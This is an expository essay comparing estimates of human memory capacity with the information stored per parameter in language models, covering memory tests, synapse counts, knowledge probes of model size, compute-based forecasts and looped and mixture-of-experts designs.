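Psychologists can test what a person remembers without measuring synapses. Researchers can similarly test a language model by asking it questions, even if its developer keeps the parameters secret. Like the experiments with invented facts, both kinds of test measure recoverable information. But the testers did not choose what the person or the model learned, and they can ask about only a small sample of it.

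### A billion bits over a lifetime

Early estimates of human memory were based on the brain's biology. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019), Mollica and Piantadosi cite two such upper bounds: 10 trillion bits, from the number of synapses in the cortex, and 100 billion billion bits, from the number of nerve impulses in a lifetime. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory tests instead.

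Landauer used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, and later took a test. People who had not studied the material could still guess some answers correctly, so he counted only the advantage of those who had studied it as memory. He divided that advantage, in bits, by the study time to get a rate of learning.

Landauer imagined that the brain stores a random code for each picture it sees. Suppose the codes are 14 bits long, which allows 16,384 different codes, and a person has seen 2,500 pictures. A new picture then has about a 14% chance of matching a stored code by accident. If asked which of two pictures they had seen before, the person would have to guess in about 14% of trials and would get half of those wrong. A score of 93% therefore implies about 14 bits per picture. Landauer's own range was 10 to 14 bits per item, and Mollica and Piantadosi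 cite a later experiment that gave 13.8.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, a summary of Landauer's work, gives a rate of about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. The step from there to a lifetime is simple:

1. Sixteen waking hours contain 57,600 seconds, so a person would store about 115,000 bits a day, or 42 million a year.
2. Over 70 years, with no forgetting, that comes to 2.9 billion bits.
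3. Forgetting reduces the total. If half of what people learned disappeared every 20 years, they would have about 1.1 billion bits left at age 70. If half disappeared every 10 years, they would have 0.6 billion.

The two forgetting rates are only examples, but they show why the estimate stays near a billion even if the true rate is quite uncertain. Landauer also tried other methods, and according to Mollica and Piantadosi they all gave totals of the same order of magnitude.

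### Objections to Landauer's figure

Some of the assumptions make the figure too high. People in a memory experiment concentrate on unfamiliar material, whereas much of an ordinary day repeats the day before. The estimate of 14 bits per picture is also too high, because a recognition test shows only which codes are on the list. Specifying 2,500 of 16,384 codes in no particular order takes about 10,000 bits, or 4 bits per picture.

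The omissions probably matter more, and they make the figure too low. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* points out that Landauer did not measure how much people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle. The tests also miss most of what people learn about how to see and hear, such as how to tell two friends' voices apart, and they miss any memory that no question prompts. Paul Reber, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, objects that people take in far more than they can report remembering.

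Hunter published a critique, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), in the same journal. Landauer's reply was titled *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*, which fairly describes what the billion-bit estimate can support.

### One and a half megabytes for a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated one part of a lifetime's learning in more detail. For each component of English, they calculated a learner's uncertainty before learning it and subtracted the uncertainty that remains in an adult. The results, in bits, were:

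| Component | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sound sequences of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess is about 1.5 megabytes, or 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. Each component needed its own method:

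- **Speech sounds.** English has about 50 by their count, and recognizing each one takes about 15 bits of knowledge about features such as pitch and timing.
- **Sound sequences.** A simple statistical model that knows which sounds tend to follow which needs 16 bits to specify a typical word. Better models need fewer, so they assumed 10 bits for each of 40,000 words and idioms.
- **Word meanings.** They treated a meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions. Learning a word narrows the possibilities by about one bit per dimension, or 300 bits in all.
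- **Word frequencies.** They asked 251 people which of two words was more common. The answers were right 77% of the time, which they modelled as four levels of frequency, or 2 bits per word.
- **Grammar.** A three-word sentence can be grouped in two ways, so knowing the right one is worth 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, worth 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main structures of English.

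Word meanings make up 96% of the total and are the least certain part. The lower bound assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only need to match them to words, which takes about 14 bits per word instead of 300. The estimate therefore depends on what the learner is assumed to know already, much as Morris and colleagues' measure of memorized text depends on the reference model.

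The paper also seems to contain a mathematical error. Its formula for many dimensions gives half as many bits per dimension as its formula for one dimension. Correcting the error would double the best guess for word meanings to 24 million bits and raise the total to about 3 megabytes, which is still the same order of magnitude.

Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 12.5 million bits leaves out tone of voice, the conventions of conversation, the accents of particular speakers and knowledge of which words tend to follow one another. Language models are trained to predict which words follow others. At 2 bits per parameter, about 6 million parameters could hold 12.5 million bits, but a network of that size would not necessarily know English as well as an adult does.

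Apart from word frequencies, most of this estimate is based on descriptions of English rather than tests of what individual speakers know. The estimate is about 1% of Landauer's figure, so even a large error in it would hardly change the lifetime total.

### One hundred-thousandth of a bit per synapse

According to Scientific American, the brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 or more connections each, or about 100 trillion synapses. Dividing Landauer's estimate of a billion bits by 100 trillion gives 0.00001 bits per synapse. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* cites counts from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, which would make the answer up to ten times larger or smaller.

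Hardware-based estimates are far higher. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* quotes a common calculation that assumes one byte per synapse and gets 100 terabytes, 800,000 times Landauer's figure. Estimates of 4 to 5 bits per synapse, based on counting distinguishable synapse sizes, exceed Landauer's figure by nearly as large a factor.

This gap does not show that synapses are nearly empty, mainly because a lifetime is too short to fill them through the kind of learning that Landauer measured. At 42 million bits a year, storing one bit for every synapse would take 2.4 million years. Even if people forgot nothing, his method could not have given a figure much above 0.00003 bits per synapse, whatever the true capacity. An artificial network that is much too large for its training data also stores far less per parameter than it could hold.

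The division also spreads the billion bits over many synapses that control movement, process vision or keep the body running, and tests of facts and pictures don't measure what those synapses have learned. Other synapses may hold copies of the same memory. Landauer suggested that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has much more storage than those facts require.

One hundred-thousandth of a bit per synapse is therefore a rough lower bound on what the brain stores, because it would be too high if people learn much less outside the laboratory. We can infer almost nothing from it about how much a synapse could hold.

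### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Companies that sell access to their language models often don't publish the models' parameter counts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first posted in April 2026, Bojie Li tried to infer these counts from the facts the models can reproduce. Reasoning can't reveal the year an obscure bridge opened, so a model that reproduces many such facts must have enough parameters to store them.

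The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity:

1. A language model wrote most of the easy questions. The harder ones came mainly from public databases. They ask, for example, when a museum opened, or what a computer scientist works on, together with one paper, system, institution or colleague as evidence.
2. Six models of increasing size, from half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, served to sort the questions. A question belongs to the third level if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Bojie Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.
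3. An automatic check found 89 faulty questions, mostly about people or places that share a name with others. That left 1,311.
4. A model's score is its share of correct answers, averaged over the seven levels. Wrong answers and refusals both count as zero.

Bojie Li then tested 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The fitted line passes through about 40% at 10 billion parameters and 72% at a trillion. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

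Some of this close fit may arise because the test keeps only questions on which larger models did at least as well as smaller ones. But scores on SimpleQA, an independent test of factual knowledge, followed model size almost as closely (R² = 0.904), although they were published for only ten of the models.

To measure the error, Bojie Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the models with published sizes are large enough to anchor estimates above a trillion, so the real uncertainty in that range is wider than the interval.

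A change of only 8 percentage points in a model's score changes its estimated parameter count by a factor of 3.2, and the model's behaviour can easily shift the score by that much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters, and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Bojie Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model, and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

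Letting a model reason before it answers can raise its score without changing its parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17 points, which on the fitted line would imply a model 12 times as large. The average gain across 30 models was only 2.3 points, but the DeepSeek result shows that a test can miss much of the knowledge a model stores.

### What the probes show about knowledge per parameter

The results can't be converted into bits per parameter, because nobody knows how many other facts each model has stored. They do suggest that models of the same size learn roughly similar amounts of factual knowledge from ordinary training. If one design stored ten times as much per parameter as another, its models would score about 16 points above the line.

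They also agree with two findings from controlled experiments. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted scores better (R² = 0.67) than the number active at a time (R² = 0.41). And how often a fact appears in the training text seems to matter more than how famous its subject is. A text about a famous bridge, for example, nearly always names it but seldom says when it opened. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time.

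Knowledge per parameter has changed little in recent years. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, knowledge scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not significantly different from zero. The Densing Law, a proposed trend in which capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, predicts a rise of 1.29 points a month. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month.

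Bojie Li concludes that factual knowledge does not compress. The data rule out the rapid doubling but are consistent with slower progress. The upper end of the confidence interval is a gain of 0.33 points a month, which on the fitted line would make a model look about 1.8 times larger after a year.

### People and models side by side

The calculation for synapses also works for a language model. Choosing among 500 plausible founding years takes about 9 bits. If every correct answer counts as 9 bits, a trillion-parameter model that scores 72% demonstrably stores about 8,500 bits, or less than one hundred-millionth of a bit per parameter.

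| | What the figure covers | Bits | Connections | Bits per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (Landauer) | A lifetime, extrapolated from memory tests | 1 billion | 100 trillion | 0.00001 |
| Person (Mollica and Piantadosi) | One language | 12.5 million | 100 trillion | 0.0000001 |
| Trillion-parameter model | Correct answers to 1,311 questions | 8,500 | 1 trillion | 0.00000001 |
| Network trained on invented facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Everything it was trained to recall | Up to 1 billion | Up to 500 million | 2 |

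The third row is the smallest because the test has so few questions, even though the model could probably store a trillion bits or more. Landauer's figure would also be tiny if it counted only the answers people gave in the experiments. It reaches a billion bits because it extends a rate of learning over a whole life, and no such rate is available for the trillion-parameter model. The first three rows therefore can't be used to rank people against models, and only the last row measures a capacity.

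A matched measurement would need:

- **The same new material**, drawn at random so that neither the person nor the model could know or work out any of it.
- **Equal practice**, with the same number of exposures and the same delay before the test.
- **The same questions and scoring**, with credit for partial knowledge, no refusals and a correction for guessing.
- **Enough material to reach a limit**, so that learning more no longer raises the total recalled.
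- **A check on older knowledge**, because new facts may displace what the learner knew before.
- **A count of the connections available for the task.** For the model, researchers can choose which parameters training may change. For a person, nobody knows which synapses could have stored the material.

Researchers could meet the first three conditions with a list of invented facts and a few weeks of volunteers' time, which would let them compare how quickly people and models learn. They could not meet the fourth condition with people, who would run out of time long before they filled the storage capacity of their synapses.

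## Which figure should brain-machine comparisons use

Comparisons between brains and language models usually start with the number of connections, which is far higher in the brain. The size of the brain's advantage in bits depends on how many bits the writer assigns to each parameter and each synapse.

### A coincidence at five bits

Collins and colleagues made the comparison in 2016, a year after Bartol and colleagues published their estimate for synapses. They noted that about 5 bits per parameter was in "surprising agreement" with 4.7 bits per synapse, but gave no reason why the two should match.

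The match between 5 bits per parameter and 4.7 bits per synapse is probably a coincidence. The first figure measures how much label information trained networks could reproduce, while the second comes from counting the spine sizes an anatomist could tell apart. Subtracting the noise from the synapse figure lowers it to about 2.3 bits, and most later experiments with transformers found between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

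Collins and colleagues also suggested that their result showed how far engineers could compress each weight without hurting performance, noting that another group had happened to use 5 bits per weight in part of a compressed network. Allen-Zhu and Li's later results don't support this. Their networks stored only 2 bits per parameter, yet rounding their weights to 4 bits lost more than half of that.

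Informal comparisons online have used the same numbers. Some treat one parameter as roughly one synapse, because a synapse holds about 5 bits and models still work when their parameters are compressed to 8 or even 4 bits. This compares a figure based on the number of distinguishable synapse sizes with the number of bits used to store a parameter. A half-joking version assumes a bee has a billion synapses, so a trillion-parameter model would be equal to a thousand bees. Others think a typical synapse holds less than one bit, in which case a total of 10^15 bits for the human brain would be far too high.

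It is also easy to confuse bits with states. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites Bartol and colleagues for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", but they estimated 4.7 bits, or 26 states. A synapse with 4.7 states would store only 2.2 bits. The paper estimates the brain's total memory at 10^15 bytes, or 1,000 terabytes, which is more than either figure implies. Even at 4.7 bits each, the paper's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would hold only 59 to 590 terabytes. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's conclusions, which concern processing speed.

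### Forecasts that start from computation

Two influential reports avoided the problem by comparing computation instead of storage. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks. The simplest part of the estimate covers signals passing through synapses:

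1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.
2. Each spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can represent this with one addition.
3. The brain's synapses therefore need about 10^13 to 10^15 operations per second.

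Carlsmith then asked how precise those operations would have to be. Published estimates ranged from 0.25 to 5 bits per synapse, including the 4.7 bits from Bartol and colleagues. Estimates for quantities such as a neuron's voltage ranged from 6 to 7 bits. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough and left precision out of the rest of his report.

This is a reasonable use of distinguishable levels. A simulation needs enough bits to represent each synapse's strength as finely as the brain does, and 8 bits is more than any of the estimates requires. For this purpose, it doesn't matter how much of the variation in strength reflects learning.

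Carlsmith treated memory as a separate requirement and gave an example of computation substituting for it. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all its synaptic weights, so the program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to forecast when AI might transform society. Cotra needed a parameter count for such a system, but derived it from computation rather than from the capacity of a synapse:

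1. The system would perform about 10^16 operations per second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain.
2. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. Keeping up with human speech, reading and reactions would take roughly 0.1 to 10 of these passes per second.
3. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so the system would need 10^13 to 10^17 parameters.

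Cotra settled on a distribution centred on 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The two counts are close partly because Cotra's estimate starts from the brain's computation, so the match is not independent evidence that a parameter does as much as a synapse. Cotra also warned that some designs, including mixture-of-experts models, have a very different ratio of computation to parameters.

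Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's forecast underestimated the annual growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). That error was about how fast the industry would grow, so it doesn't test the comparison between parameters and synapses.

### One model, one brain and several answers

The following table compares a model with a trillion parameters to a brain with 100 trillion synapses. Each total is the number of connections multiplied by the bits assigned to each.

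| Figure for each parameter | Figure for each synapse | Model's total | Brain's total | Brain's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One connection | One connection | 1 trillion connections | 100 trillion connections | 100-fold |
| 16 bits of storage space | 4.7 bits of distinguishable sizes | 16 trillion bits | 470 trillion bits | 29-fold |
| 4 bits of storage space | 4.7 bits of distinguishable sizes | 4 trillion bits | 470 trillion bits | 118-fold |
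| 2 bits of recoverable facts | 4.7 bits of distinguishable sizes | 2 trillion bits | 470 trillion bits | 235-fold |
| 2 bits of recoverable facts | 2.3 bits of mutual information (rat CA1) | 2 trillion bits | 230 trillion bits | 115-fold |
| 2 bits of recoverable facts | 0.4 bits of mutual information (mouse visual cortex) | 2 trillion bits | 40 trillion bits | 20-fold |

Each of the three rows that use 4.7 bits mixes two kinds of quantity. The last two rows are more consistent, because both figures in each row estimate how much information a connection carries about something else, which is the training facts for a parameter and an assumed target size for a synapse.

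The brain's 115-fold lead is close to the 100-fold ratio of synapses to parameters only because the estimates of 2 bits per parameter and 2.3 bits per synapse happen to be similar. The lead also depends on extending measurements of 10 pairs of rat synapses to the whole human brain. Replacing the CA1 figure with the visual cortex estimate cuts the lead to 20-fold. Keeping the CA1 figure but using the 3.6 bits per parameter from random data gives 64-fold.

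Even these rows aren't exactly comparable. Researchers recovered the facts from the network's outputs but measured the spines directly. The brain may be able to recover much less information from the spines than researchers can by measuring them.

The choice of figures changes the brain's lead by a factor of eight, from 29-fold to 235-fold. Uncertainty about the number of synapses matters about as much, since Carlsmith's upper estimate of 10^15 would multiply every lead in the table by ten. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* gives an intermediate estimate of about 600 trillion, based on 86 billion neurons with 7,000 connections each. It puts the brain's lead over GPT-4 at about 300-fold by raw count, which implies that GPT-4 has around 2 trillion connections.

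Combining the two sources of uncertainty widens the range from 29-fold to 2,350-fold. Better synapse counts could reduce the uncertainty from one source, but the other depends on what the comparison is for.

### Bit-width for memory and the cost of arithmetic

An engineer fitting a model into memory needs to know its bit-width. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The hardware has to hold and move all those bits whether or not they contain any knowledge.

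Moving parameters from memory can limit a model's speed. According to Sharma, NVIDIA's B200, a chip for AI systems, reads about 8 terabytes per second from memory. At that rate, reading a trillion parameters once would take a quarter of a second at 16 bits and a sixteenth of a second at 4 bits. In practice, several chips would share the work, but the fourfold difference would remain.

Lower precision saves energy too. According to the manufacturer's peak figures in Sharma's paper, the B200 can perform about 4 trillion operations per joule at 16 bits and 40 trillion at 4 bits. Recoverable information would be a poor guide to energy and memory use, because Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored almost exactly the same facts at 8 bits as at 16, in half the space.

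A running model has to keep in memory both its parameters and temporary results for the text it has already processed. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes models that send their signals through the same layers four times, which would normally make these results take four times as much space. The paper reports that keeping only the last loop's results while the model writes an answer barely lowered accuracy on a test of school mathematics, from 78.92% to 78.85%.

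Synapses have no bit-width, so the argument applies to a brain only when someone wants to simulate it. A computer would need 100 terabytes to store 100 trillion synaptic strengths at Carlsmith's 8 bits each, and more to record which neurons each synapse connects. This doesn't mean that the brain has learned 100 terabytes of information.

### Stored information for knowledge

Someone who wants to know how many facts a model can hold should use recoverable information. For example, a trillion bits of random facts would fit into about 500 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Dividing by a bit-width of 16 instead would give 62.5 billion parameters, but a network of that size trained in the usual way would fail to learn most of the facts.

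A rough estimate of recoverable information is more useful for brain-machine comparisons than a parameter's exact bit-width, which measures a different quantity. The drawback is that recoverable information depends on the training and the data, so it isn't a fixed property of a parameter.

A more serious problem is that synapses have no matching figure. No experiment has taught a brain random facts until it could store no more. The mutual-information estimates are the closest substitute, and they vary more than tenfold between brain regions and preparations. A comparison of stored knowledge should therefore give a range for the brain rather than a single number.

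Some people who estimate the brain's capacity also object that a circuit designed to run quickly, or on little energy, may need many connections that each store very little. Storing the same information in fewer connections could make the circuit slower or less efficient. If so, the number of bits the brain stores would be a poor guide to the size of artificial network needed to match it. Mixture-of-experts models offer a way to examine this trade-off.

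### Why neither figure measures computation

An ordinary language model uses nearly every parameter for each token, in one multiplication and one addition, so twice as many parameters mean about twice as much arithmetic. Its parameter count is therefore a fair guide to both storage and computation. This is not true of two other designs, one with more storage relative to computation and one with less.

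Allen-Zhu and Li built their mixture-of-experts networks by replacing each feed-forward layer with 32 smaller ones, called experts. For a network of width d, the calculation for one layer is:

- The attention part has 4d² parameters, all of which the network uses for every token.
- Each expert has 2d² parameters, so the 32 experts have 64d².
- The network sends each token to one expert, so it uses 4d² + 2d², or 6d², of its 68d² parameters. That is 8.8%.

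If capacity depended only on the parameters in use at any moment, it would have fallen about 11-fold. It fell only 1.3-fold after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1.5-fold after 100. After the 1.3-fold drop, the network still stores about 1.5 bits per parameter (2 / 1.3). If all of that knowledge were in the parameters used on a given token, each would have to store 17 bits, which is more than a 16-bit parameter can hold. Much of the knowledge must therefore be in experts that the network isn't using at that moment.

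The result gives limited support to the argument about efficient circuits. These networks stored somewhat less per parameter in exchange for using far less computation, but the loss was too small for sparse activity alone to explain why a synapse would store much less than a parameter.

Looped models do the reverse. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes looping as a trade of extra computation for the reuse of parameters.

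In the capacity test from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, a model with four loops used about four times as much arithmetic as a model with one but stored about the same number of facts.

The next table compares the two designs with an ordinary network that has the same total number of parameters.

| Network | Parameters | Arithmetic per token | Facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|
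| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 experts, one used at a time | 1 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Four loops | 1 | About 4 | About 1 |

The amount of arithmetic differs by a factor of about 45 between the last two rows, but the number of facts differs by a factor of only 1.3. Knowing the bits per parameter isn't enough to tell which of these networks does more computation.

Designers can also hold computation steady while changing storage. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares an ordinary model with models of the same width that repeat a block of middle layers two, four or eight times. The looped models have about 61%, 41% and 31% as many parameters, but do roughly the same amount of arithmetic because they reuse them. At 2 bits per parameter, the model with eight loops would hold less than a third as many facts as the ordinary one. *Tying the Loop* (2026) combines looping with experts by sharing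 expert layers.

### What extra computation adds

The same stored parameters can produce very different results depending on how long the model runs. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* introduces Ouro, a family of looped models trained to use four loops. The table shows how two of them scored with fewer or more than four.

| Loops | MMLU, 2.6-billion-parameter base model | OlympiadBench, 1.4-billion-parameter reasoning model |
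|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.6% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 66.8% |

OlympiadBench consists of difficult science and mathematics problems. Within each column, every row has the same number of parameters. The first row exaggerates the effect because the models had learned to give their best answer after four loops. The results still show that a parameter count can't predict performance unless the amount of computation is also known.

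The amount of computation isn't enough for a comparison either. In the same researchers' arithmetic tests, a three-layer looped network did about as much calculation as an ordinary 12-layer network, which had four times as many layers to store parameters in. The looped network got 92% of the longest problems right, while the ordinary one got 35%. On problems with at most 10 operations, they got 98% and 94%. The researchers suggest that sharing parameters makes it easier for a network to learn a procedure it has to repeat.

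In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained networks on biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 invented people, then tried to read the facts from the networks' internal signals after each loop. They trained a small decoder for each loop on some of the people and tested it on others.

The decoders recovered almost the same number of bits after the last loop whether the network had four loops or eight. The facts became readable gradually, and later when there were more of them. In the eight-loop networks, recovery reached 95% of its final level about 48% of the way through for 20,000 people, and 84% of the way through for 100,000.

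These networks weren't at capacity. The five details that the researchers scored for each of 100,000 people come to about 4.7 million bits in total, or roughly one bit for each parameter in the shared layers. The experiment therefore shows when a network can retrieve the facts it has stored, but doesn't set a new limit on how many it can store.

The delay also depended on training. When Massoli and colleagues trained the networks to give the right answer after every loop, not just the last, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop. At least in these tests, looping wasn't necessary for recalling single facts.

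Extra computation is more useful for combining stored facts than for adding new ones. In a second experiment, a network had to follow chains such as "the teacher of the instructor of A" using facts stored in its parameters. Massoli and colleagues found that they could read the people or things along the chain, in order, from the network's internal signals. When they replaced the signal for one of these with the signal for another, the network continued from the replacement and changed its final answer. When the replacement signal represented the same person or thing but came from a different chain, the network kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. The extra computation was therefore using facts the network had already stored.

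Brains also reuse their connections, and how often they do so affects the comparison. Suppose a trillion-parameter model processes 10 tokens per second and uses every parameter for each token, at two operations per parameter. It then performs 2 × 10^13 operations per second. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses puts the brain at between half and 50 times that rate. If the model used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, the brain would perform about 6 to 570 times as many operations as the model. Running either model ten times faster would divide these ratios by ten, but the amount of information stored would stay the same.

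Bits per synapse and the number of synapses leave out much of what a neuron does. The Royal Society of Biology notes that a biological neuron's output depends on the inputs it received recently, whereas a standard artificial neuron keeps no such memory. Carlsmith's full estimate, which also covers what determines when neurons fire and how they learn, extends to 10^17 operations per second.

### More knowledge in fewer connections

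According to Fortune (2023), the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the 500 billion to a trillion in the technology behind ChatGPT. He said that GPT-4, despite having fewer connections, knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person, perhaps because it has a "much better learning algorithm".

Hinton made the same point in an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, which Digital Scholarship quotes. He said a chatbot knows far more with its trillion connections than a person does with 100 trillion, which suggested to him that "it's got a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

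The capacity measurements make the first part of this argument plausible. Landauer estimated that a person remembers about a billion bits. A model that stored several hundred times as many facts would need a few hundred billion bits, well below the roughly 2 trillion that a trillion parameters could hold.

The second part doesn't follow, because the model was trained on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words per minute, day and night for 80 years, would read about 10.5 billion words. The small Ouro models were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, which is hundreds of times as much text. A person who knows less after reading so much less may have an equally good or better learning algorithm.

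Networks also needed about 1,000 exposures to each invented fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, while people can often remember a fact after hearing it once or twice. Hinton's comparison measures how much knowledge each connection stores, but a fair test of a learning algorithm would also measure how much experience the algorithm needed to learn it.

Many of the brain's connections also serve functions that a test of general knowledge doesn't measure. The Royal Society of Biology doubts that competence depends only on size, pointing out that a bee can perform complex tasks with only about 100,000 neurons.

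A defender of Hinton's view could answer that these replies explain why the brain stores few facts per synapse but don't show that it learns as well as a model does. Training clearly can pack a broad range of knowledge into relatively few parameters. Nobody has shown whether a brain could do the same with as few synapses, because a human life is too short to fill the synapses a person has.

Hinton has also given an explanation that doesn't require a better algorithm. According to Analytics India Magazine, he argues that digital models have an advantage because they can be copied and the copies can share knowledge efficiently, although they need much more power than a brain. A thousand copies of a model can each train on different text and then combine their parameter changes. People can't copy synapse strengths from one brain to another, so each person has to learn the same facts separately.
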